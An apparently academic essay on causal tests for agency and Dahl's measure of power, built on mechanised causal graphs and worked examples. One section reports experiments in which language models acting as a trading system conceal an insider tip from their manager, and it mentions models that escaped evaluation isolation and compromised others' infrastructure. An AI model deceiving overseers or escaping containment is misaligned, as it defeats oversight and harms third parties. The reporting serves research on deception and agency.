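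In Koller and Milch's story, Bob's rule for calling a tree doctor is relevant to whether Alice should poison the tree, because her plan could fail if he calls one whenever the tree looks sick. But Alice's rule for poisoning is not relevant to Bob's decision, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and its chance of surviving depends on whether it is sick and whether he calls the doctor, not on how it became sick.

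The test for strategic relevance is called s-reachability. To find out whether V's mechanism is relevant to a decision D, we add a variable to the graph that controls how V works. We then ask whether someone who already knows what the decision-maker saw and chose could learn anything from this variable about the decision-maker's utilities that D can affect. If the graph's structure allows this, V is s-reachable from D, and the algorithm draws the arrow Ṽ → D̃.

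Whether a route is open depends on what the person already knows:

- Where one variable leads to another through a third, knowing the one in the middle closes the route. Knowing a common cause of two variables also closes the route between them.
- Where two variables have a common effect, the route between them is closed unless the person knows that effect or something it leads to.

This explains why the chance of rain mattered to Mr Jones's decision rule only if he had to set the sprinkler the night before. Seeing the weather first closes the route from the dial through the rain to the grass. The mouse doesn't know where it will end up or whether it will get the cheese, so both of its routes are open and both mechanisms are relevant.

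A card game from Koller and Milch shows why common effects matter. The first player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. The second player sees the bet but not the card, then decides whether to bet too. Both players' payoffs depend on the card. The first player's rule for betting matters even after the second player has seen the bet, because the bet is a common effect of the card and the rule, so seeing it opens a route between them. If the first player bets only on high cards, the second player can infer from a bet that the card is high, but if the first player always bets, the bet gives no information about the card.

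Koller and Milch proved that if a decision rule is not s-reachable from a decision, it is never relevant to that decision. If the rule is s-reachable, it is relevant in at least one game with the same graph, but perhaps not in the game at hand, because the probabilities and payoffs might hide its influence. Kenton and colleagues solve this problem by letting the experimenter change all the mechanisms freely. If a mechanism could matter in some game with that graph, the experimenter can create such a game and see the decision rule change.

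Once the mechanism arrows are in place, the third algorithm marks some of them as terminal. It marks Ũ → D̃ when U is a utility of the agent who makes decision D and there is a path from D to U that doesn't pass through another of that agent's utilities. The pseudocode in Kenton and colleagues omits the requirement that U be a utility, although the surrounding prose and the supporting lemma include it. Code that followed the pseudocode literally would mark the arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule as terminal, and so misclassify position as a utility.

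Kenton and colleagues also prove that the second algorithm undoes the third. Converting a game graph that satisfies their assumptions into a mechanised causal graph and back gives the same game graph. Going from a mechanised causal graph to a game graph and back can lose information, because a game graph can't represent arrows into the mechanisms of chance variables. For example, the wired toy mouse's steering responds to the switch, but the conversion would leave three ordinary chance variables and lose that connection. This round trip recovers a mechanised graph that came from a game satisfying the assumptions, as long as every mechanism node with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge.

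### When the answer is guaranteed to be right

According to the main theorem, the first two algorithms together exactly recover the game graph of a system that really is a game, with its true decisions, utilities and agents, as long as five assumptions hold.

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to one another but not to anybody else's. To check this, draw an arrow from each decision to each of the same agent's utilities that it can affect without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected piece of this drawing must contain all of one agent's decisions and utilities, with at least one of each, and nobody else's. In the proof, this supplies a utility against which to test each decision, and it makes the colours come out right.
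2. After any mechanism intervention, every agent chooses what is best for them in every situation they might face. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium. It ensures that the mouse switches sides when the other side becomes better.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order. This ensures that the mouse doesn't switch without a reason, for example when the belt has made its choice irrelevant.
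4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. This prevents the algorithm from mistaking other variables for decisions.
5. A mechanism intervention can make a variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way. This means that the experimenter can always set up a decisive experiment.

The decisive experiment in the proof makes each variable on the path from the decision to the utility copy the one before it, and makes everything else ignore the decision. For the mouse, this means removing the ice (p = 1) and always putting the cheese on the right (q = 1). The mouse goes right and gets the cheese every time. The experimenter then reverses the last link by always putting the cheese on the left (q = 0), and the mouse goes left. The correct direction now succeeds with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, so the change cannot be too small to matter. When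 the experimenter then cuts the decision off from everything downstream, all decision rules are equally good, and the mouse stops responding to the cheese's position. The edge is therefore terminal, and the algorithm correctly labels the decision and the utility.

The proof must also show that position and other means don't get labelled as utilities. If the experimenter cuts position off from the cheese and fixes all other mechanisms, no change to the ice can alter the mouse's expected utility. The assumptions about optimal choice and ties then imply that the mouse won't change its rule, so no terminal edge can come from the ice.

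Finally, the algorithm has to determine what each agent can see, which isn't always apparent from what the agent does. If watering were free, Mr Jones might water every day, and his behaviour wouldn't show that he had looked at the weather. But if the experimenter gives him the rule "water only when it's dry" and he follows it, the arrow from rain to sprinkler appears.

Requiring agents to choose well "in every situation" can affect which arrows appear in the graph. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* compares this with the weaker requirement that the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium. In its job market, workers know whether they are hard-working or lazy, so the proportion of hard-working people shouldn't affect what is best for either type. But if everybody were hard-working, the part of the rule for lazy workers would never apply, so an equilibrium could include any instruction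 there. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* therefore draws an arrow from the proportion of hard-working people to the worker's rule under the weaker requirement, but not under the stronger one. The same would be true for Mr Jones if it always rained, since his rule for dry days would never apply.

Another assumption is that the equations for the mechanisms have exactly one solution. The fixed order for breaking ties helps by reducing a set of equally good rules to one, but it can't help if a game has several equilibria for other reasons, as many do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* also gives each mechanism a function, but allows more than one solution, each of which yields its own ordinary causal model of the object-level variables. This seems a better starting point for studying threats and promises, though the theorem would need a new proof.

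According to the theorem, the algorithm finds every real decision and never labels anything else a decision. Proving the first claim takes a substantial argument, centred on the decisive experiment. The second follows almost immediately from the assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal edges, because the algorithm labels a variable a decision exactly when it has one. So if we test B and find an incoming terminal edge, the theorem gives us little independent reason to conclude that B is a decision. We also have to believe that only a decision would have behaved this way.

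Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the algorithm still finds a decision, though it may also produce false positives. The model must include one of the agent's utilities or a variable on the path from the decision to that utility. That variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Some mechanism intervention must also change the agent's best policy, and the experimenter must carry it out in a way that lets the policy respond. For example, if we left the cheese out of the mouse's graph, we would still find that the mouse makes a decision, but we would mistake its position for what it wants.

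With a real person, these conditions are much easier to meet than the full five. Nobody chooses optimally after every conceivable change, but it is often enough to find one change that matters to the person and tell them about it. If B doesn't respond, B may not be deciding, or the experimenter may just have picked a change B doesn't care about.

### A chain with no agents

Kenton and colleagues also include a system with no agents, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. We could think of rain making a road wet and the wet road lengthening a car's braking distance. The object-level graph has the same shape as the mouse's. But if we fit the car with better tyres, the rain still wets the road, and if we improve the drainage, it rains just as often. The first algorithm therefore finds no arrows between the mechanisms, and so no terminal edges. Without terminal edges, the second algorithm finds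 no decisions or utilities and returns an ordinary causal graph with three round nodes.

An ordinary wind-up mouse pointed to the right finds the cheese with probability 0.70 on the original ice, exactly like the real mouse. Object-level interventions also affect both mice in the same way. If we place either one on the left for one round, it finds the cheese with probability 0.1. They differ only when q changes to 0.1 and stays there. The real mouse then learns to go left and its probability of finding the cheese returns to 0.70, while the toy keeps going right and its probability drops to 0.30.

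*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that this contrast depends on how we draw the model, since the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism nodes. If we treat the iciness, the cheese distribution and the mouse's rule as ordinary variables, the algorithm finds no agent, although nothing about the mouse has changed. This strengthens Carey's worry, because how the modeller divides up the variables can decide the result before any experiment is run. The paper also argues for measuring goal-directedness by degrees, based on errors in predicting a system's behaviour, rather than giving a yes or no answer. A mouse that adapts when q falls to 0.4 and one that adapts only when it falls to 0.1 both count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition, though the first seems better at pursuing cheese.

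## Checking the verdict: what was tested, and when the answer is wrong

A thermostat follows one fixed rule, which turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. Switching between the two may look like adaptation, but the rule stays the same. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room instead. An existing thermostat would keep using its old rule, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

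They say something similar about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. After training, the policy is frozen and is generally not an agent.

The verdict therefore depends on what we count as part of the system and how long we give it to adapt. Suppose a sergeant has drilled a soldier to drop flat when a whistle blows. If somebody warns the soldier one second before the whistle that dropping has become dangerous, the soldier may drop anyway. After a week of new drills, the soldier stays standing. Dropping flat fails the test if the soldier has a second to adapt and passes if the soldier has a week, but only the first result bears on whether the soldier was deciding when the whistle blew. When we test B, we should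 give it about as much time to adapt as it would have in the situation we want to know about.

### Telling a language model that the consequences have changed

A language model's weights are usually frozen after training too, but we can describe new consequences to the model in words. Suppose a language model orders stock for a shop. If we tell it that customers no longer mind waiting, and it stops paying for express delivery, has it adapted?

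If we draw the announcement as an object-level variable that the model observes, as Mr Jones observes the weather, its decision rule hasn't changed, because the rule already determined what the model would order after reading those words. If we instead treat the announcement as a way of carrying out a mechanism intervention, the model's rule for the rest of the conversation did change, and the model passes. The second drawing seems fairer, because the first would disqualify people too. An employee who reads an email about a new penalty is also observing something, and we could describe the employee's brain as a fixed function of everything it has ever taken in.

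*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) also counts responses to announcements as adaptation. It studies agents that know what has changed in their environment but can't retrain in it. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so good decisions require knowing how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

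They prove that any agent that chooses well after a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. To see why, suppose Mr Jones has to set his sprinkler the night before. With the same payoffs as before, he should water unless the chance of rain is above 0.9. A cloud-seeding company announces that it will make it rain on a random fraction r of days and leave the other days alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the new chance is r + (1 − r)p. An experimenter who knows what Mr Jones wants, but nothing about the local climate, can raise r until Mr Jones stops watering. If he stops at r = 6/7, then 6/7 + p/7 = 0.9, so p = 0.3.

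The proof extends this idea to mixtures of changes to every variable. For almost all tasks it covers, the points at which the agent switches decisions are enough to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility. If the agent's choices fall slightly short of the best, the error in the recovered model grows linearly with the shortfall.

These proofs cover only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the utility through the environment. Mr Jones's sprinkler fits, but the mouse's choice doesn't, because it affects the utility through the mouse's position. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to tasks like the mouse's, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, obtains the result "even under mediation".

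One sensible response from the shop's language model is weak evidence that it has a model of what its orders bring about, because its training data probably included many remarks about express delivery being a waste of money when nobody is in a hurry. Sensible responses to dozens of unfamiliar changes would be better evidence. The kind of change also matters. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which studies agents that can pursue many goals, concludes that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than adapting to new tasks. So telling the model that customers no longer mind waiting is a more demanding test than telling it to minimise costs.

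A later paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), defines an agent as a map that gives a policy for every change to the environment, and calls it "robustly capable" if that policy is always optimal. For example, if something interferes with the wind measurements, a robustly capable agent stops relying on them and estimates the wind from its prior beliefs or other measurements. This definition is convenient for proving theorems, but it can't replace the agent test. A map that gives the same policy for every change also meets the definition, so even the thermostat would count as an agent, though not a robustly capable one.

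### Whose objective is it?

Even a model that adapts well might be pursuing an objective that somebody else supplied. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that adapting to an injected objective doesn't show that the objective is the model's own. If the model acts on an objective in the prompt, we can explain the behaviour without supposing that the model has any further objective. Shkolnikov compares this to a person reading out a misleading script, who may deceive the listener using a strategy that came from whoever wrote the script.

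Shkolnikov tested two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in a simulated stock-trading firm. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives a secret tip about a merger and trades on it. It must then say whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model preferred the answer that concealed the tip, before any random sampling of its words.

One experiment closely resembles the agent test. The prompt gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns, and concealing the tip either kept the trade's gains or lost them. If the model were pursuing the stated objective, adding that objective should have made it conceal more in the first case and less in the second. With positively worded questions, adding the objective increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment kept the gains, but also by 3 points when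 concealment lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points.

The models' apparent failure on the test proves little. The comparison was exploratory, and Shkolnikov's checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs correctly fell below the required standard. The models may have failed to respond because they had the payoffs wrong, just as B may not respond to an announcement that B doesn't believe.

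The models' preference for concealment did depend on whether it could mislead anyone. It was 33 points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when Alpha's manager didn't already know about the tip. The size of this difference depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but 8 points and 1 point with negatively worded ones. An experimenter who had used only the negative wording might have concluded that the manager's knowledge had no effect on Qwen.

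Shkolnikov's standard for agency is stricter than Kenton and colleagues' because it requires the objective to belong to the system itself. This seems too strict as a test of whether something makes decisions. An employee may adopt a sales target only because the company set it, yet still decide how to meet it. But the origin of an objective matters when we ask who has power over whom. If A wrote B's objective, B's actions may adapt to their consequences while B's aims depend on A. The graph should therefore include A's choice of objective.

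The same question arises about the software around a model. Shkolnikov discusses an incident in which models taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their intended isolation and compromised other organisations' infrastructure. The prompt supplied the objective, while the surrounding software kept calling the model, returned observations to it and continued the task. One could test the model together with this software, as one could test the thermostat together with its designers. If the objective disappears when we remove the prompt or the software, it came from outside the model. But Shkolnikov warns that if the model carries on, that alone does not prove that it has an objective, because a model without one also keeps producing text until it generates a stop token.

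### Two agents drawn as one

The agent test can also detect the right responses but attribute them to the wrong parties. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. The human knows their own preferences, the robot sees what the human does, and both have the same utility.

For example, a person who wants either tea or coffee rings a bell once or twice, and a robot hears the bell and brings a drink. Both get a utility of 1 if the drink is right. Terminal edges run from the mechanism of this utility to both decision rules, so the second algorithm gives the person and the robot the same colour, as if they were a single agent. Kenton and colleagues believe the mechanised causal graph is correct and the mistake comes from the colouring.

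One sign of the error is that the two rules depend on each other. The person needs to know how the robot interprets the bell, and the robot needs to know what the person means by it. A single agent that remembered which drink it wanted wouldn't need to work out the meaning of its own signal. Kenton and colleagues suggest requiring sufficient recall, which means that the arrows among one agent's decision rules contain no cycles. This would separate the person from the robot. However, if the robot could see which drink the person wanted, it would not need to know the person's rule for ringing the bell. The cycle would disappear, and sufficient recall alone would not separate them.

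If the algorithm merges A and B into one agent, we can't state the claim that A has power over B. The person may ring a bell and get the robot to bring coffee when it would otherwise have brought tea. This fits Dahl's intuitive idea of power, but the game graph shows only one agent carrying out a plan.

The algorithm can also merge opponents into one agent. In the example of the two agents, where one wants as many bicycles as possible and the other wants as few as possible, we would draw one node for the number of bicycles. Both agents value that number for its own sake, though in opposite directions, so the algorithm gives them the same colour. A robber and a victim who both care who ends up with the wallet would also become one agent. The experimenter can notice this error by checking how each responds to a change that gives both of them control over where the wallet goes, since they will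 use that control in opposite ways.

### A decision-maker labelled as chance

In another of their examples, one agent's action affects the other agent's utility but not its own. Suppose a shopkeeper turns on a hidden camera on some nights. The camera can't stop a theft, but it gets the thief convicted. The shopkeeper cares only whether a theft happens. A thief can't tell whether the camera is on, and gains 1 from a theft if it is off but loses 3 if it is on.

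If the camera is on with probability g, the thief's expected gain from stealing is (1 − g) − 3g = 1 − 4g. If the shopkeeper uses the camera on a random 30% of nights and lets this be known, the expected gain is −0.2, so the thief stays away. But on any particular night, turning on the camera has no effect on whether there is a theft. The shopkeeper's influence comes entirely through the path from the shopkeeper's rule to the thief's rule, then to the theft and the shopkeeper's loss.

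The first algorithm holds the thief's rule fixed when it tests what the shopkeeper responds to. The camera then makes no difference to the shopkeeper's utility, so the algorithm finds no terminal edge into the shopkeeper's rule. The second algorithm therefore labels both the camera and the shopkeeper's loss as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues note that their assumptions about rational choice exclude agents who use their policies to influence others in this way.

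This is a serious problem for studying power, because the shopkeeper obviously has a form of power over the thief. In the graph, the camera looks like bad weather that happens to keep thieves at home. If we made the same mistake about B, we would wrongly conclude that A was influencing a process in which nobody made a decision.

We can detect the error by repeating the experiment without fixing the thief's rule. Suppose an insurer starts paying more for stolen goods than they are worth, so the shopkeeper now wants thefts. If the thief can learn about the shopkeeper's policy, the shopkeeper has a reason to stop using the camera. The shopkeeper has no such reason when the thief's rule is fixed. If the shopkeeper responds only when the thief's rule can change, this suggests that the shopkeeper is using the policy to influence the thief. We could also add a sign in the window that states how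 often the camera is on. The sign is an object-level variable that affects the thief, so it creates an ordinary path from something the shopkeeper chooses to something the shopkeeper values.

### A system whose parts don't share its aim

The third example is an actor-critic system, a form of reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses these estimates to pick an action. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward.

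Kenton and colleagues model the actor's utility as the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(reward − estimate)², so it depends only on the estimate's accuracy. An estimate of 0.8 followed by a reward of 1 gives the critic a utility of −0.04, while a correct estimate gives it 0 whether the reward is 0 or 1. So neither part has reward as its utility, but together they choose actions that bring high reward. If the environment changes so that a different action brings the most reward, the critic's estimates change and the actor follows them.

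The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out a seemingly reasonable way to draw this system with only the critic as an agent. In that drawing, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's estimates to its utility, so a standard analysis of the critic's incentives would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either of them. The agent test identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the standard analysis is only for single agents. Kenton and colleagues say that a concept of incentives is needed that captures what the actor and critic jointly influence. A coarser drawing with just the action, the state and the reward correctly shows the whole system's aim.

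Organisations can work in the same way. Suppose a debt-collection firm pays an analyst to predict accurately how much each debtor will pay after each type of letter, and a clerk sends the letter with the highest prediction. If debtors become more afraid of lawyers than of bailiffs, the firm will start sending letters about lawyers. Yet drawing the analyst as the only agent would make it look as if nobody is trying to influence the debtors. To find out whether the firm has power over debtors, we should draw its choice of letter as one decision, or find a way to combine what its members do. Asking each employee about their aims could miss this power.

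### Leaving out a variable

The labels depend on which variables the graph includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If we leave out correctness, the finished thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer chooses the blueprint to get that kind of thermometer. If we instead leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision with correctness as its utility.

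The last result occurs because removing the blueprint from the graph changes what the thermometer's mechanism node represents. The node used to describe how a blueprint turns into a thermometer, but now it describes which thermometers get made, and that depends on how people measure temperature. The designer's decision still affects the graph, but it is wrongly placed at the thermometer.

The same thing can happen to the knee reflex. Suppose a doctor taps a patient's knee because the kick helps with a diagnosis. If the graph includes the tap, the tap is the decision, and the way the leg responds to it doesn't change when kicks stop being informative. If we leave out the tap, we see only that kicks happen when they are useful and stop when they aren't. If we then cut the link from the kick to the diagnosis, the kicks no longer respond to their usefulness, because the doctor has no reason to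 tap. The kick meets both conditions for a terminal edge, so the algorithm labels it a decision.

So a test of B has to include what A does. Otherwise, the test could give B the label that belongs to A, and somebody with no choice could appear to be choosing.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of dependence affects every part of agency. They start from four conditions, each of which requires the observer to make a choice:

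- An agent has a boundary. For a person using a stick, we could draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick.
- It is the source of its own actions. Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues, since the answer depends on which causal variables we include.
- It has a goal. But we could describe even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° as having the goal of setting it to 20°.
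- It adapts to what it experiences. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts in one sense, but in another sense it never changes.

They call the combination of these choices a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of a system's agency depends on the frame used. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a precise definition of reference frames to future work.

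The argument for stating the frame is good, but calling the choice of frame "arbitrary" seems too strong. In the thermometer example, all three drawings correctly represent something about a designer who wanted accurate readings. In the knee example, leaving out the tap gives a misleading answer if we want to know whether the patient decided to kick. A question about power already settles part of the frame, because it specifies A, B and an action by each. The modeller still has to choose how much time B gets to adapt and which of B's possible aims to include. Abel and colleagues also consider choosing frames by how well the frames predict or explain behaviour, but don't defend a particular principle.

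### Other criteria on the same cases

Two other approaches are meant to identify agents from their actual behaviour, rather than from how they would respond if their actions had different consequences. Both draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat something as having goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent acts to achieve a goal. They give the two descriptions equal prior probability. If the observed behaviour has probability M_g under a mixture of possible goals and M_d under a mixture of possible devices, then

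P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

A falling stone is a device, because its path is easier to predict from Newtonian physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would take a huge list of numbers to describe mechanically, while the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. A frozen policy can therefore be a clear agent by this criterion, although it would generally fail the test of Kenton and colleagues without its training process.

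Kenton and colleagues object that compression can't help when the possible behaviours are already very simple. We can check this by applying the formulas from Orseau and colleagues to a mouse that always faces the same choice between left and right. Suppose it goes right k times in T rounds. The device description gives this sequence a probability of 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)), where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds from T. If the possible goals are reaching the left side and reaching the right side, the agent description gives the same probability. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at 0.5, however long we watch and whatever the mouse does.

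The evidence for an agent is stronger if the mouse can see where the cheese is. Suppose it goes straight to the cheese in ten rounds, five with the cheese on each side. The device description needs a separate rule for each side and gives this behaviour a probability of 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The agent description needs only one goal and gives it a probability of 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 36/47, or about 0.77. But a toy with a sensor that steered it towards cheese would get the same score.

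*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a score instead of a probability. The score measures how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues a goal, perhaps imperfectly, than by guessing at random. For example, suppose a mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese also gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

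The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In a simulated grid with a cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but 21.4 when it covered two, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score is zero for any goal the system can't affect.

The table applies the three criteria to the two mice and two other systems. The mice are on the original ice, can't see the cheese and always go right. The scores for the mice and the thermostat follow from the formulas above.

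| System | Does it adapt to changed consequences? | Is it easier to describe by a goal? | How well does a goal predict its choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mouse, going right | Yes, an agent | Undecided (0.5) | 0.69, the maximum |
| Wind-up mouse, pointed right | No | Undecided (0.5) | 0.69, the maximum |
| Working thermostat | Only with its designers | Borderline | 0.69 for each on-or-off choice |
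| Frozen Go-playing network | Generally only with its training | Yes, an agent | Depends on how well it plays |

Only the first criterion distinguishes the two mice, because it alone depends on what would happen if the cheese moved. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges this weakness and suggests applying its score to behaviour after interventions. That wouldn't be enough with the score as defined, because a system that reliably does the worst thing for a goal scores as highly as one that does the best thing. The paper also mentions a version that is negative for systems that do worse than chance. With that version, if most of the cheese moved to the left, the real mouse would learn to go left and score 0.69 again, while the toy would score −0.69. Combining the approaches in this way would give a graded score that also distinguishes the toy from the real mouse.

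Rajcic and Søgaard describe cases that are difficult for scores based on observed behaviour. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding it, so we can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't tell whether it was trying to reach the black hole. An experimenter who can change the environment has a better chance of telling such cases apart, since putting cheese in the maze would soon separate the searching mouse from the wandering one.

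Their objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could offer cream cheese or feed the mouse beforehand, but each experiment distinguishes only between goals that somebody has thought to compare. They make the same objection to methods that look inside a system, such as the classifiers Xu and Rivera trained to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. Such a classifier might detect that a tennis player has a goal without showing whether the goal is to win or to win in under an hour.

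### Has anyone run the test?

Kenton and colleagues analyse their examples by reasoning about what each system would do. In 2024, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* described their algorithm as theoretical rather than practical, and contrasted it with the paper's own experiments in the simulated grid.

Later researchers have tested parts of the idea. Richens and Everitt used the choices of simulated agents to recover causal models of 1,000 randomly generated environments, and measured how the errors varied with how far the agents' choices fell short of the best ones. They already knew which variable was the decision and what the agents' utility was, so they did not test whether an agent was present. Shkolnikov changed the consequences for real language models, but didn't search for all the arrows or cut the links that must be cut to identify a terminal edge.

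## Measuring one person's power over another in the graph

Dahl's main numerical example of power involves a student called Jones, who is no relation to the Mr Jones with the lawn. Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading *The Great Transformation*, a work of economic history, over the holidays if his teacher doesn't mention it. A polite request makes no difference. The teacher, Dahl himself, then threatens to fail Jones unless he reads the book, and the chance rises to about 99 in 100. Dahl's measure M (for *Macht*, the German word for power) is the probability that B does x if A does w, minus the probability that B does x if A does not:

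M = p₁ − p₂ = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

For the polite request, M is 0, so the measure applies to a particular act and a particular response. Dahl calls the right to fail Jones the base of his power, the threat its means, and Jones's reading its scope. M is 1 if A always gets B to do something B would never otherwise do. M can also be negative. If a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy goes swimming because of the request when he would otherwise have stayed, M is −1. Dahl admits that people don't ordinarily call this power.

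M can rank two people's power only if they seek comparable responses from comparable people. Dahl could get ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought it would be arbitrary to say which had more power unless someone first decided to treat the two relationships as comparable.

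### Time lag and connection

Dahl adds two necessary conditions: A must act before B responds, and A and B must have some connection. He illustrates the time lag with a company president whose top officials comply with every new policy as soon as he announces it. The president seems to run the company, but the head of sales had suggested each policy to him first. Dahl leaves "connection" undefined and uses it mainly to rule out cases early in an inquiry.

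A causal graph can represent both conditions. If A's action affects B's, a path of arrows leads from A's action to B's, and no path can lead back, because the object-level graph has no cycles. But B's action can follow A's, and A and B can be in contact, without A having influenced B.

Dahl met a version of this problem when he, March and Nasatir ranked 34 US senators by their influence over the Senate's votes from 1946 to 1954. Nobody had recorded what each senator did before each vote, so they inferred it from how the senator voted. One measure Dahl considered for such data, M\*, is the probability that a bill passes if the senator works for it, minus the probability that it passes if the senator works against it. Dahl imagined a "chameleon" who takes no position beforehand, guesses what the majority will do and votes the same way. A chameleon who always guessed right would have an M\*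 of 1, the highest possible, despite influencing nobody.

Dahl thought the conceptual problem was easy, because we can treat a chameleon's behaviour as doing nothing. He thought the hard part was getting records of what senators did before the vote. I'm less sure that better records would be enough. Suppose the chameleon gives a speech the day before each vote, supporting whatever he expects to win. He now acts before his colleagues, he is connected to them through the speech, and M\* is still 1. We could dismiss the speech as "doing nothing" only if we already knew that it had no effect.

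### Replacing observation with intervention

In *Dahl's power and republican freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2008) considers Dahl's analysis of power basically sound but in need of "a few more or less minor corrections". One is that the probabilities have to be causal.

We can put made-up numbers on a case of this kind. Suppose you send a friend flowers whenever the friend is in hospital and at no other time. At noon, the friend is in bed with probability 0.9 if in hospital and 0.1 if not. By Dahl's formula, your flowers have an M of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 over whether your friend stays in bed, though they have no effect on it. The version with interventions is

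M = P(x | do(w)) − P(x | do(not w))

The do operation removes the arrow from your friend's illness to your sending flowers. If your friend's chance of being in hospital is h, your friend is in bed with probability 0.1 + 0.8h whether or not we make you send flowers, so M is 0. M is also 0 for the chameleon if a coin toss decides which side he speaks for and his colleagues vote as they would have anyway.

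Dahl nearly included this correction. When he introduces Jones, he asks the reader to assume that nothing else relevant in Jones's environment has changed, which is what do() guarantees. But his formula leaves this assumption out and uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The correction is compatible with his refusal to equate power with cause, since it only requires that A's action produce the difference in probability.

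### A Jones who decides

Dahl gives the probabilities but not Jones's reasons. The following illustrative model uses made-up numbers chosen to match Dahl's. Reading the book is worth 1 to Jones, and failing the course is worth −98. The effort of reading, e, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and Jones knows it before he decides. If the teacher has threatened him and he doesn't read, the teacher carries out the threat with probability r, which Jones also knows. Without a threat, the teacher never fails him over the book.

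- If there is no threat, Jones gets 1 − e from reading and 0 from not reading. He reads if e is below 1, so p₂ = 0.01.
- If there is a threat, not reading costs him 98r on average. He reads if e is below 1 + 98r, so p₁ = 0.01 + 0.98r.

This gives M = 0.98r, which equals Dahl's 0.98 if the teacher always carries out the threat.

The graph has five object-level variables: the threat, the effort, whether Jones reads, whether he fails, and his payoff. The value of r belongs to the mechanism node for failing. When threatened, Jones follows a decision rule with a cut-off at 1 + 98r, which depends on r, so an arrow runs from the mechanism for failing to his decision rule. No arrow runs to his decision rule from the mechanism for effort, because he sees the effort before he decides.

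Observed frequencies can understate power as well as overstate it. Suppose r is 1, and the teacher can tell how much effort the book will take each student and threatens only those who wouldn't otherwise read it. Every student the teacher doesn't threaten reads the book. Of those the teacher threatens, students with an effort above 99 still refuse, so 98 out of 99 read it. Dahl's formula with conditional probabilities gives 98/99 − 1, or about −0.01, as if the threats slightly discouraged reading. When the formula uses interventions instead, M is 0.98.

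Suppose a second Jones does what teachers tell him out of habit. If he has been threatened over a book, he reads it unless the effort is above 99. Otherwise, he reads it only if the effort is below 1. If r is 1, the two Joneses do the same thing at every level of effort, with or without a threat. They have the same M, and no experiment that sets only the threat or the effort on one occasion could distinguish them.

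They differ when the teacher becomes less likely to carry out the threat and Jones learns of it. The table shows M in each case.

| Chance that the teacher carries out the threat (r) | Calculating Jones, told of r | Calculating Jones, who still believes r is 1 | Habitual Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

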